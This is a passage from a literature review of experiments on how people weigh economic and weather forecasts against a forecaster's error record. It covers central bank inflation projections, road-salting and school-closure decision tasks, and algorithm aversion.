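Rholes and Petersen had predicted that people would use the projection less. They reasoned that people combine the central bank's projection with their own extrapolation from past inflation, and give the extrapolation more weight when the bank reports more uncertainty. This resembles the benchmark weight, except that there the effect of a band depends on how precise people had thought the projection was. The experiment did not measure that, so the fall in use could in principle have been a justified correction.

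The accuracy results count against that reading. In groups, people who saw the band made slightly larger errors than people who saw the projection alone, and the difference was statistically significant at both horizons. They were also about 0.14 percentage points less sure of their own predictions. The band seems to have reduced overreliance very little, if at all, and mostly caused people to neglect a useful forecast.

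But in the simulated economy, unlike with hurricanes, a projection was more likely to come true if people followed it, because the computerised bank assumed that everyone would forecast rationally. When a band leads some members of a group to stop following the projection, it becomes a worse guide for the rest. Rholes and Petersen concluded that projections worked largely by helping people coordinate, which would make a band a bigger drawback for a central bank than for a weather service. The effect on the economy as a whole was also modest, since neither kind of projection made inflation significantly more stable in groups.

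Professional audiences may react to bands differently from students in a laboratory, and Rholes and Petersen cite evidence that short-term interest rates respond to changes in the width and tilt of the Bank of England's fan charts. Their own band also differed from the Bank's because it was based on the rules of the simulated economy, not on past forecast errors. It showed participants how far inflation might stray from the projection but did not summarize how accurate earlier projections had been.

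## Experiments that show people an economic forecaster's record

Three other experiments showed people a forecaster's actual errors. McMahon and Rholes showed a chart of a central bank's last twelve quarterly forecasts, Beckmann and colleagues gave a count of a professional forecaster's large errors, and Bulutay used a single sentence about the European Central Bank's average error. The first two experiments compared good records with bad ones, and only Bulutay's included a group that saw the forecast without a record.

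### Better and worse records

McMahon and Rholes recruited participants in the United States through an online platform. A chart showed them inflation for twelve quarters, one quarter at a time, alongside a central bank's forecasts. A note beside the chart gave the bank's average error for each of the three years and for the whole period. Participants then forecast inflation for the thirteenth quarter and gave a range that they thought would almost certainly contain it. After answering, they saw the bank's forecast for that quarter and could revise both answers. A perfect forecast earned a dollar, and each percentage point of error halved the payment. The computer picked one set of answers at random to pay for, so participants had as much reason to take care over their first estimate as over the revised one.

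In one part of the experiment, 528 people each saw one of five versions of the same history. Inflation was identical in all five. The researchers changed only the size of the bank's forecast errors, keeping the average error the same in each of the three years. The benchmark weights below are derived from the deviations McMahon and Rholes report, and the last two columns give the average payment that participants' forecasts would have earned.

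| Bank's average miss (percentage points) | Average weight on the new forecast | Benchmark weight | Payment for first estimate | Payment for revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 71% | 84% | $0.37 | $0.72 |
| 0.36 | 58% | 70% | $0.34 | $0.56 |
| 0.60 | 58% | 61% | $0.34 | $0.54 |
| 0.83 | 60% | 54% | $0.32 | $0.48 |
| 1.71 | 47% | 41% | $0.32 | $0.38 |

People relied more on the bank when its record was better, but they adjusted less than they should have. The benchmark weight falls by 43 percentage points from the best record to the worst, while the actual weight falls by only 24. The actual weight hardly changes across the middle three rows, although the average miss more than doubles. Participants gave the two most accurate banks significantly less weight than the benchmark. They gave the two least accurate banks slightly more, but that difference could be due to chance.

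Participants' clearest mistake was relying too little on accurate forecasts, which cost them money. McMahon and Rholes made each new forecast miss by roughly as much as the previous year's forecasts had. Adopting the best bank's forecast would therefore have earned a participant about $0.91, compared with the $0.72 that participants averaged. Adopting the worst bank's forecast would have earned about $0.31, a little less than participants made by moving roughly halfway toward it.

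The benchmark is the ratio from the first section, except that McMahon and Rholes use the bank's mean absolute error instead of the error variance. Variance grows with the square of the errors, so their benchmark differs too little between banks with better and worse records. If participants' stated uncertainty is also a typical error in percentage points, squaring both figures would raise the benchmark for the best bank from 84% to about 96% and lower it for the worst from 41% to about 33%. This conversion is rough because it starts from group averages, but it suggests that people responded even less to differences between records than the table implies.

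By the benchmark, people who were less sure of their first estimate should have moved further towards the bank's forecast, but in this part of the experiment they did not. They also seem to have been far too sure of themselves. The average payment for the first range was two cents or less out of a possible dollar, so inflation must almost always have fallen outside it. All five groups were forecasting the same quarter, however, so this may reflect a single unusually large surprise. Still, McMahon and Rholes think people underused the best forecasts because they trusted their own estimates too much. If so, a better display of the bank's errors would solve only part of the problem, because readers also need to know how those errors compare with their own, and most people have never kept a record of theirs.

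In McMahon and Rholes's experiment, the new forecast changed along with the record, but Beckmann and colleagues showed two of their groups the same forecast, 2.90%. One group of 257 people saw the record with two large misses in ten, and the other, of 259, saw the one with six. The benchmark weights calculated earlier for these records were 0.78 and 0.37, respectively.

The average estimates are not much help in checking this, because the first estimates in both groups fell on either side of 2.90% and already averaged close to it. Across Beckmann and colleagues' four display formats, the average estimate went from 2.46% to 2.44% with the better record and from 2.78% to 2.73% with the worse one. The spread of the estimates is more informative, since people who move towards the same number end up closer together. In the plainest format, the standard deviation fell from 4.4 points to 1.1 with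 the better record and from 4.1 to 1.2 with the worse one. If everyone had closed the same share of the gap, the weights on the forecast would be about 0.74 and 0.71. This calculation is crude, and a few people with extreme first estimates can dominate it. In the other three formats, the comparison did not consistently favour either record. But there is no sign of the large difference in reliance that the two records warranted.

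Beckmann and colleagues write that people updated less in response to forecasts from less accurate professionals. However, their main regressions of those updates test the effect of the forecast's format, not the forecaster's record. People closed about 86% of the gap when the forecast was a single printed number, and about 62% when they had to read it off a graph with awkwardly spaced labels.

The record did affect how sure people felt. The group that saw the better record went from expecting 4.9 large misses in ten of themselves to expecting 4.6, while the group that saw the worse one went from 4.9 to 5.3. Across all the forecasts in the experiment, each additional miss in the professional's record raised this number by about 0.17, a statistically significant effect. So participants had read the record and understood whether it was good or bad, but it changed their confidence more than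 their estimates.

The increase to 5.3 is inconsistent with the benchmark. Even a poor forecast is of some use, so a rational reader should have become surer after seeing either one, expecting about 1.5 misses in ten with the better record and about four with the worse. Participants may have reasonably concluded that if a professional misses by a point in six years out of ten, inflation must be hard for anyone to predict. If so, some people take an error record as information about the economy rather than about whether to follow this particular forecaster.

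### When the errors happened

Real forecasters rarely miss by the same amount every year, so McMahon and Rholes used another part of their experiment to vary when the errors came, while keeping their average size at 0.83 points. They modelled one history on the Bank of England's forecasts from 2010 to 2012, with the average miss falling from 1.71 points in the first year to 0.65 in the second and 0.13 in the third. A second history reversed that order, and a third had an average miss of 0.83 points every year. Each of 516 participants saw all three, in varying order.

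Participants gave the improving bank a weight of 64%, the steady bank 59% and the deteriorating bank 11%. The first two weights do not differ significantly, but the third is far below both. The screen showed the same overall average each time, so people who relied on that average alone would have given the three banks the same weight.

McMahon and Rholes then estimated how quickly old errors lost their influence. From the weights participants gave, they worked out the typical error participants must have had in mind, then looked for a rate of forgetting that would produce it. In their formula, the latest error gets a share λ of the total weight, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. They estimated λ at 0.245 for the improving bank and 0.622 for the deteriorating one. The last four quarters therefore made up about 67% of the judgement for the improving bank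 and 98% for the deteriorating one, compared with 33% under equal weighting. Applied to the yearly averages, these rates mean that participants treated the improving bank as if it typically missed by about 0.35 points and the deteriorating bank as if it missed by about 1.7.

McMahon and Rholes found a similar pattern, with recent errors dominating, in two more versions of the experiment. In one, with 518 people, the bank had forecast inflation too high instead of too low. In the other, 504 people forecast average inflation over the next three years. The pattern therefore does not seem to depend on a particular dislike of unexpectedly high inflation or on the short horizon of the original test.

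McMahon and Rholes also conclude that a central bank loses credibility faster than it can rebuild it, because they estimated a stronger recency bias for the deteriorating bank than for the improving one. The evidence for this is weaker. Their estimate for the improving bank assumes that people who forgot all its old errors would give it the full benchmark weight of 84%, but people who had seen only misses of 0.13 points for three years gave the bank 71%. Some of what looks like a long memory for old mistakes could therefore be the general underuse of accurate forecasts.

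Histories with the same final year sometimes led to very different average weights. (The averages here differ somewhat from those above.) The average weight was 68% after three excellent years and 71% after one excellent year that followed two worse ones, so on this measure one good year was enough to repair the bank's standing. But the average was only 18% after one terrible year that followed two better ones, compared with 45% after three terrible years in a row. Recency can't explain this gap, because the last four quarters were equally bad in both histories and the bank's earlier record was better in the one that led to the lower weight. Participants may have seen the sudden deterioration as a sign that the bank's method had stopped working. McMahon and Rholes suggest that people find consistency reassuring, even when forecasts are consistently inaccurate.

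Bias in the forecasts also complicates the comparison. Over the three years, the steady bank's forecasts had almost no bias, but the improving and deteriorating banks had both forecast inflation about half a point too low on average. A careful reader would add half a point to either bank's new forecast before deciding how far to follow it. McMahon and Rholes recalculated the weights as if participants had done this, and got 28% for the improving bank and 16% for the deteriorating one. The difference remained statistically significant but shrank from 53 points to about 12. On these figures, participants no longer relied on a bank with one excellent year nearly as much as on a bank with three, which fits the claim that rebuilding is slow. But the recalculation applies the full correction to the improving bank even though its latest misses were tiny. Participants who looked mainly at the last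 year would have corrected by much less, so the true gap probably lies between the two estimates.

It is also debatable whether this is a bias. McMahon and Rholes use the term because participants departed from equal weighting, which they defend as natural for a record of only twelve quarters. But the new forecasts missed by roughly as much as those of the final year, so the recent errors were the better guide in this experiment. Participants largely ignored the deteriorating bank's new forecast, and their own estimates earned $0.68 on average both before and after they saw it. Adopting the forecast would have earned them about $0.31, though they had no way of knowing that the final year's large errors would continue.

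An overall average doesn't show when a forecaster's errors occurred, and people who can see the timing give it a lot of weight. If a publisher begins or ends the record a year earlier, reliance might therefore change even more than the benchmark calculations in the first section suggested.

### Projections in laboratory economies

In McMahon and Rholes's experiment, participants looked at a finished record, and their forecasts had no effect on inflation. In several other experiments, participants watched a central bank's errors accumulate while their own expectations helped determine inflation. Ahrens, Lustenhouwer and Tettamanzi (2022), in *The Stabilizing Effects of Publishing Strategic Central Bank Projections*, put 168 participants into groups of seven for 37 periods. In some groups, the member who had forecast best in the first eight periods became the central banker and published a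 projection for the others. In other groups, a computer either produced the projections with an algorithm or drew them at random from between −5% and 5%. Control groups had no published projections.

Participants were more likely to forecast within 0.05 points of the new projection if the previous one had been accurate. They also learned to discount worthless projections. Ahrens and colleagues estimated how strongly each participant's forecasts followed the published projections. The median estimate was 0.8 when a person made the projections and 0.2 when they were random.

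This evidence also suggests that people can start relying on a forecaster again within a few periods. Ahrens and colleagues used an index of how close participants' forecasts were to the projection, where one means that everybody matched it. Late in the experiment, a series of shocks pushed every economy into recession, and the index fell from 0.9 to 0.5 in the groups with an algorithm. In the groups that had seen random projections, the algorithm took over at that point, and the index rose from 0.0 to 0.4 despite the recession. It may matter, though, that the earlier projections had been pure noise and not the honest mistakes of a competent bank.

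As in Rholes and Petersen's economy, though, projections become accurate partly because people follow them. Ahrens and colleagues partly address this by accounting for how much people had used the projections before, but an experiment in which the researchers set the errors would be a cleaner test.

Reliance does not always fall after a forecaster makes an error. Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen (2016), in *Coordinating expectations through central bank projections*, ran 24 laboratory economies in which an automated central bank published either nothing or one of three kinds of projection. After larger recent errors, participants became less likely to use projections of interest rates, or projections of output and inflation that assumed people extrapolate from the past. But when the output and inflation projections assumed that people form rational expectations, errors did not significantly affect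 use. This result is surprising because Mokhtarzadeh and Petersen had expected the extrapolating version to predict better and so protect the bank's credibility. They note that interest-rate projections were hard to translate into forecasts of inflation and output, and people used them little from the start.

Petersen (2014), in *Forecast Error Information and Heterogeneous Expectations in Learning-to-Forecast Experiments*, studied the effect of showing people their own errors rather than a forecaster's. In four sessions participants saw their latest errors on the main screen, and in five others they had to open a second screen to find them. When the errors were on the main screen, inexperienced participants overreacted to them less and forecast more accurately, but the advantage faded as they gained experience. Participants had no published forecast to weigh against their own, so the experiment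 doesn't show whether a reader who sees both her own record and the forecaster's would come closer to giving the published forecast the right weight, as the overconfidence of McMahon and Rholes's participants suggests she might.

### Explaining a bad year

Central banks with a poor recent forecasting record usually comment on it. McMahon and Rholes tested the effect of such comments on 679 people, who saw the bank with the deteriorating record last, after the other two histories. Its new forecast came with one of six short statements. The control statement said only that the bank uses forecasts to guide its decisions and that forecasts are never perfect. The other five added that the bank had underpredicted inflation over the past year and that its best guess was for inflation to fall in the next quarter. Four of these also gave a cause, either pandemic supply shortages or interest rates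 that the bank had kept too low for too long, and said whether the bank had been more or less accurate than private forecasters and other central banks.

All five fuller statements increased reliance, by 21 to 30 percentage points compared with the control. The statement that admitted the miss and repeated the outlook without an excuse had the largest estimated gain, but the differences between the five were small compared with their margins of error. Whether the bank blamed the pandemic or its own policy made no detectable difference. Comparison with other forecasters mattered only when McMahon and Rholes corrected for the bank's bias. The weight was then 44% if the bank had done better than its peers and 10% if it had done worse.

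These gains probably overstate what a statement would achieve compared with no statement. People who read the control statement relied on the bank less than people who saw the same history with no text, perhaps because the extra reading distracted them. The five statements also combined an admission of error with a plain-language version of the new forecast, so the experiment can't show which of the two persuaded people. The chart already showed the miss and its direction.

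Relying more on the forecast did not clearly help participants. The new forecast from the bank with the deteriorating record was about as poor as its recent ones, and after participants saw it, changes in the average payment for their estimates ranged from a one-cent fall to a five-cent rise. McMahon and Rholes present the statements as a way for a bank to recover lost influence, which may be what the bank wants. But an explanation helps the audience only if it gives them a good reason to expect smaller errors in future, and "our best guess is that inflation will decrease" gives no such reason.

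### Adding a record to a forecast

Bulutay analysed 4,863 of the 5,527 German households that took part in the first survey. Each household stated what inflation it expected in 2024 and then read the irrelevant population figure, the ECB's projection alone, or the projection with the ECB's forecasting record. Two groups read the record, and one of them first guessed the average error. Afterwards, every household gave the lowest and highest inflation rates it thought possible for 2024. Bulutay used the midpoint as the household's revised estimate and the gap between the two rates as its uncertainty.

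Even the comparison group's estimates moved, because the question changed between the two answers and the irrelevant number may also have influenced them. The table therefore gives the additional weight that the other groups placed on the ECB's projection.

| What households saw | Additional weight on the projection | Range between lowest and highest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant figure | – | 6.4 |
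| Projection alone | 22 points | 5.3 |
| Projection and record | 21 points | 5.1 |
| Own guess, then projection and record | 25 points | 4.9 |

The projection itself had a substantial effect. Adding the record had no detectable further effect on households' estimates or uncertainty unless they had guessed first. Households that guessed before seeing the record put about three points more weight on the projection than those shown the projection alone, but this difference was significant only at the loose 10% level. The evidence that their range was narrower is stronger, since chance alone would produce so large a difference only about one time in a thousand.

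This response is very small compared with the fourfold increase in the first section's worked example. Most people had a mistaken estimate to correct, since only 13.5% guessed the average miss correctly and nearly everyone else overestimated it.

Perhaps many people who had not guessed the average miss skimmed the sentence about past misses, while those who had guessed noticed it because it contradicted their answer. Bulutay concludes that a correction has to stand out to work. That seems plausible, but no group guessed the average miss and then read the projection without the record, so some of the difference could come from the guessing itself. For instance, people who have just thought about forecast errors may read the next paragraph more carefully.

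Another possible reason is that the record ended in 2021, before the large misses of 2022. If German households judge forecasters mainly by their latest errors, as McMahon and Rholes's participants did, they may have been sensible to ignore a record that left those errors out. A stronger response would also have been hard to interpret, because households would have relied more on the ECB without having seen its worst misses.

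The record also raised trust slightly. Together, the two groups that saw it reported about 0.05 standard deviations more trust in the ECB than the group that saw only the projection. When 57% of the participants answered the survey again a month later, no group trusted the ECB detectably more than the comparison group. One effect on spending plans did last. Households that had guessed first were 3.7 percentage points less likely than those that saw only the projection to say they would spend more on major purchases such as cars and furniture. But Bulutay tested several outcomes at this stage, so this result could easily be due to chance.

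Bulutay argues that the record changed inflation expectations by raising trust in the ECB. Households with one standard deviation more trust in the ECB expected inflation to be an estimated 0.56 percentage points lower. To separate cause from correlation, Bulutay used trust in the European Union's Court of Justice and in media companies as stand-ins for trust in the ECB, assuming that these affect inflation expectations only through trust in the ECB. This is a strong assumption, since people who trust institutions in general may expect lower inflation anyway. Even if the estimate is right, the 0.05 standard deviation gain in trust would lower expected inflation by only about 0.03 percentage points.

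The second survey, in September 2023, measured trust but not reliance. Most of its 3,643 respondents thought the ECB's inflation forecast for 2023 would prove too low, and they trusted the bank 0.24 standard deviations less than those who thought it would be exactly right. Respondents who thought the forecast would prove too high did not trust the bank less. A central bank may therefore lose more trust from a record of forecasts that were too low than from a record of ones that were too high, but the correlation could also arise because people who distrust the bank assume that it plays down inflation.

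Respondents then saw nothing, the latest inflation rate of 5.3%, the ECB's forecast that inflation would be 6.3% by December 2023, or both figures. Afterwards they rated six statements about the ECB, including one that it communicates honestly. Seeing the forecast alone raised the average rating by 0.08 standard deviations. The largest gain was for the statement that the ECB would ensure price stability within three years. Respondents who saw both figures gave ratings 0.035 standard deviations higher than those who saw neither, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect.

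Bulutay suggests that seeing the two figures together may have shown respondents a forecast error. If so, this was a small-scale version of publishing a forecast beside its outcome, and being able to check the forecast reduced the trust people gained from learning it. But the difference between the two groups is only about one and a half standard errors. The forecast was also for December 2023, which was still three months away, so respondents were comparing it with an inflation rate it was not meant to predict.

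## Experiments in which people use forecasts and see them fail

Most people learn how accurate a forecaster is by acting on its forecasts rather than by reading its record. Several experiments reproduce this with a simple game in which participants repeatedly see a forecast, make a decision that can lose them money or points, and then learn what happened. Researchers can calculate the best decision in each round, so they can check whether people who trust a forecaster less after its errors also make better decisions.

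### Salting roads with better and worse forecasts

For the dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked students to manage a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and chose whether to spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, they paid a $6,000 penalty. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above one in six (about 17%). After each decision they saw the actual temperature, and after every 30 nights they rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 5. The dissertation covers work that LeClerc and the psychologist Susan Joslyn published in 2012 and 2015.

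In the first experiment, 304 students played for 120 nights. LeClerc used the same forecasts in both halves of the game but doubled the spread of the actual temperatures around them in one half, so the forecasts missed by 3.26°F on average in one and 6.53°F in the other. One group saw only the forecast temperature. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a recommendation from a computerised decision aid, which advised salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%.

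Doubling the errors also changed the best decision. For a forecast of 35°F with normally distributed errors, doubling them raises the chance of freezing from about 23% to about 36%. In the half with large errors, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night. Participants who noticed that the forecasts had become unreliable should therefore have salted more.

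The table shows how much more participants' decisions cost per night, on average, than the best policy. LeClerc calculated these extra costs from the chance of freezing, so luck does not affect them.

| What participants saw | Small errors, met first | Large errors, met second | Large errors, met first | Small errors, met second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | $453 | $179 |
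| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | $382 | $169 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | $452 | $165 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | $400 | $165 |

Trust fell when the errors were large, as it should have, but participants who were not shown the probability of freezing made worse decisions. LeClerc compared nights on which salting was the right choice in both halves of the experiment, among participants who met the small errors first. Those who were not shown the probability salted on 63% of these nights when errors were small and 58% when errors were large. Those who were shown it went from 64% to 72%. The first group seems to have treated an unreliable forecast as a reason not to salt, although it called for more caution.

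Even the participants who saw the chance of freezing did not do well. In the half with small errors, every group lost more than it would have by salting every night, which would have cost about $76 a night more than the best policy. Many participants who saw a probability waited for too high a chance before salting. The cutoffs that participants described averaged about 31%, or 27 days in 100. Only two participants described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty.

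LeClerc attributes this partly to a general tendency to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. The payment rule may also have contributed. Participants earned a real dollar for every $1,000 they had left above what salting every night would have left them. Salting every night therefore earned them nothing, and those who gambled and lost could not earn less than that.

The order in which participants saw the errors strongly affected their decisions and their trust. Among those who saw large errors first, being shown the chance of freezing made no significant difference to decisions in either half of the experiment. They also made worse use of the better forecasts they later received, losing an average of $169 a night, compared with $111 for participants who had started with those forecasts. Their trust in the better forecasts averaged 2.36, compared with 2.86 for the other group.

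Trust had been 2.02 during the bad forecasts, and after a month of better ones it had made up about 40% of the gap, so LeClerc's conclusion that participants could not regain lost trust is too strong. Trust did recover more slowly than in McMahon and Rholes's inflation experiment, where recency bias let a bank repair its standing with one good year. The improvement may have been hard to notice in LeClerc's experiment, because even the better forecasts had a correlation of only 0.30 with the actual temperatures. Participants who began with bad forecasts had probably also lost more money by then, which may have changed how much risk they took.

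### Good advice with many false alarms

The decision aid gave the best possible advice, yet participants followed it for only three nights on average before abandoning it. In the half with small errors, it recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, and the temperature stayed above freezing on 25 of those 42. The advice was still sound because the penalty was six times the cost of salt, but participants who had just wasted $1,000 several times might well have thought it was bad.

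In a second experiment, with 169 students, some participants read how the aid calculated its 17% threshold, and others read that its advice would pay off in the long run even if it often looked wrong on individual nights. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust compared with the advice alone. In a third experiment, with 178 students, some participants saw the chance of freezing alongside the advice. Their decisions cost $1,034 or $1,054 a night, depending on how LeClerc expressed the chance, compared with $1,121 for participants who saw only the temperature.

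LeClerc also tested whether people would follow the aid more if it raised fewer false alarms. This experiment had 388 students and a penalty of $5,000, which made the break-even chance of freezing 20%. The aid recommended salting at a different threshold in each group, and half of the participants also saw the chance of freezing. The number of missed freezes below was calculated from LeClerc's counts. The trust ratings, now on a scale from 1 to 6, combine participants who saw the chance of freezing with those who did not.

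| Chance at which the aid recommended salt | Recommendations in 60 nights | False alarm ratio | Freezes missed, out of 18 | Cost per night of always following the aid | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $963 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $920 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $963 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,138 | 2.76 |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 40% removed almost three quarters of the recommendations, but the false alarm ratio fell by only 15 percentage points, and the aid went from missing no freezes to missing most of them. The experiment therefore tested a tradeoff between false alarms and misses, and can't show the effect of a large fall in the false alarm ratio alone.

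Participants' trust in the aids did not match how much they followed them. They trusted the aid with the 40% threshold at least as much as any other, although following it would have cost them the most. LeClerc measured compliance by comparing how often participants' choices matched the advice with how often the choices of people without advice would have matched it. Compliance was 16% to 17% above that baseline for the aids with thresholds of 20% and 30%, but no higher than the baseline for the aid with the 40% threshold.

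LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, conclude that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction made no significant difference. Among participants who saw only the temperature and the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% changed the average cost from $1,050 a night to $1,033, which could be chance. Keeping the 20% threshold and showing the chance of freezing cut the cost to $991 and raised compliance from 11% above the baseline to 20%. These participants made better decisions because they relied more on advice that was good. They also did slightly better than someone who salted every night regardless of the forecast, which few groups in these experiments managed. Field studies can test whether false alarms have the same effect on people under real tornado warnings.

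### Forecasts that change and forecasts that miss

A record of past errors usually compares one forecast with each outcome, but people who follow a forecaster day by day also see forecasts change before the event. Some forecasters worry that these changes reduce trust in them. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) describes a case from western Washington State. In October 2016, forecasters there warned of extreme winds that Saturday. The threat had clearly shrunk by late Friday, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

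Burgeno and Joslyn tested whether people lose more trust in a forecast when it changes or when it is wrong, in three experiments with 683 students in the final analysis. Participants saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday of how much snow would fall on Wednesday. They then advised a school to close if they expected six inches or more. They lost two points if the school closed and six if it stayed open in heavy snow. In the main trials, Tuesday's forecast either matched Monday's or differed from it, and was either exactly right or wrong by two inches. When it was wrong, the actual snowfall was always on the other side of the six-inch threshold from the forecast.

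After participants learned the outcome, they rated their trust from 1 to 6. A wrong forecast lowered trust by 0.39 to 0.45 points across the three experiments, and a changed forecast lowered it by 0.14 to 0.35. Participants trusted changed forecasts that were right more than unchanged forecasts that were wrong, although in the third experiment this difference could have been due to chance. Holding back an update to look consistent therefore probably risks more trust than it saves.

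The decisions are more informative than the ratings. Burgeno and Joslyn balanced the types of error by having heavy snow follow half of the low forecasts and half of the high ones, so in the main trials Tuesday's forecast was useless for deciding whether to close the school. Participants lost an average of three points by staying open and two by closing, so the best policy was to close every time. Yet in the second experiment, they closed the school on 95% of the trials with an unchanged forecast of seven inches and only 9% of those with an unchanged forecast of four.

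Participants relied on those forecasts far more than their usefulness justified, even though trust had fallen after the errors. This was partly excusable, because they saw only 24 trials, and the forecast pointed to the right decision in a third of them, which Burgeno and Joslyn had added to disguise the pattern. People became more cautious when the forecast changed between Monday and Tuesday, which was an improvement. When Tuesday's forecast was four inches and Monday's had been different, they closed on 23% of trials.

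A fourth experiment used more realistic forecasts, which Burgeno adapted from records of a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. The final analysis covered 398 students, who each made 130 decisions. Half of them also saw the probability of six inches or more of snow. Each additional inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%, and seeing the probability lowered them by about 20%. Participants who saw the probability also made better decisions, closing more often when closing was worthwhile and less often when it was not. The gain was small, at about 0.06 points per decision, or roughly eight points over the whole experiment, worth about 25 cents.

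Changed forecasts slightly raised trust this time, and participants made better decisions when the two forecasts differed more. The published version, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, suggests that the changes alerted people to uncertainty and made them more cautious. But in these records the largest changes tended to come with a high chance of heavy snow, so extra caution would have led to better decisions on those days whatever had prompted it.

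In the first controlled experiment, half of the participants also saw a probability of heavy snow, which made no significant difference. The stated probabilities ranged from 30% to 60%, but heavy snow followed half the time at every level. Burgeno thinks this may be why the probabilities did not help. If so, a probability protects trust only when it is reasonably well calibrated, and people can sense poor calibration sooner than one might expect.

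### Automated predictions that fail once or three times in ten

In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) adapted the school-closure task to automated forecasting systems. Each student saw 20 snowfall predictions, from systems that pointed to the right decision either 90% or 70% of the time. Ten of the predictions came with the raw data behind them, shown as icons for temperature, humidity, air pressure and wind direction. Short ran the experiment twice, with 202 and then 161 students in the analysis.

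At the end of each set of ten predictions, students trusted the more reliable systems more. They also followed them modestly more often. They followed about 90% of the predictions from the 90% reliable systems and 82% to 85% of those from the 70% reliable systems. This fits a 2024 meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which Short cites, in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised use.

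Short argues that people should follow a system about as often as it is right, and that the students therefore depended too much on the 70% systems. That benchmark is wrong for a choice between two options, because someone who follows a 70% system on a random 70% of occasions will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). By the standard of Guo and colleagues, students should have followed even the less reliable systems every time, unless they could spot the errors.

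Students had some ability to identify which predictions to reject. They were more willing to reject a prediction close to six inches, and all the consequential errors were in predictions within two inches of that threshold. With the 70% systems and no raw data, their decisions were about as accurate as the system's predictions. With the 90% systems, second-guessing the predictions made their decisions significantly less accurate than the system's.

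The two experiments differed in what caused the errors. In the first, the raw data matched the prediction even when the prediction was wrong, as if the weather had been unpredictable. In the second, the raw data matched the actual snowfall, as if the system had miscalculated. An attentive student could in principle have caught those mistakes by comparing the raw data with the prediction.

Students in the second experiment followed the 70% systems less when they saw the raw data, but their decisions became no more accurate. This implies that they rejected about one correct prediction for every wrong one they caught. They had no instructions for turning the icons into inches of snow, so the result may reflect a confusing display. Yet 84% of them preferred the version with raw data, and they reported trusting the 70% systems more when they had it.

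In the first experiment, students made less accurate decisions with the raw data than without it. However, the two sets of predictions contained different errors, which may have affected the result. The 90% system's only error was a prediction of six inches in one set and four inches in the other, and students already doubted predictions of six inches. The thesis also offers only weak evidence on whether people forgive bad luck more easily than bad calculation, because students could learn the cause of an error only from the icons.

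### Choosing between an algorithm and a person

Short's students could overrule the system but had no other forecaster to use. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between an algorithm and a human. Algorithm aversion means choosing a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They used past students' application files to predict each student's later success as a percentile, the share of classmates the student would outperform. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students beside the true results, another made their own 15 predictions and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth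 skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus for all ten students in the next stage. The bonus paid $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

Another study repeated this with 354 people, who chose between the model and a previous participant. In two online studies, 410 and 1,036 people estimated each US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers. The last column below shows approximately how much lower the share choosing the model was among people who had seen both forecasters perform than among people who had not seen the model perform. These estimates come from the reported statistical tests and assume that between 30% and 70% of people chose the model overall.

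| Task and human alternative | Model's average miss | Human's average miss | Fall in choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, own predictions | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 40 points |
| Students, another person's predictions | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 23 points |
| Airline passengers, own predictions | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 13 points |
| Airline passengers, repeat study | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 15 points |

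Feedback on both forecasters did not prevent the effect. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even those who saw the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although this difference was not statistically significant in the first airline study.

Watching the model therefore made decisions worse, since people in every group would have earned more on average by choosing it. But the loss was modest. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned $1.78 on average and people's own $1.38, so a 40-point fall in the share of people choosing the model cost the average person about 16 cents, or 9% of what the model would have earned. In the larger airline study, the cost was about three cents out of 49.

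People who lost faith in the model had some justification. If the true percentiles were spread evenly from 0 to 100, answering 50 every time would miss by 25 on average. The model was only slightly better than that, and the humans were worse. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed that 47% of the model's predictions would fall within five percentiles, while the bonuses imply that about 18% did. Seeing the model alone lowered the guess to 28%, which was closer to the implied figure.

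Participants' mistake was to correct their view of themselves much less than their view of the model. People who had seen neither forecaster thought 37% of their own predictions would be that close, but the true figure was about 14%. Those who had seen both still estimated 32%. Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one. McMahon and Rholes suspected that the same overconfidence led their participants to make too little use of an accurate central bank's forecasts.

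The effect also appeared, though less strongly, when the alternative was another person, so overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. But people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, so they did not start out disliking algorithms.

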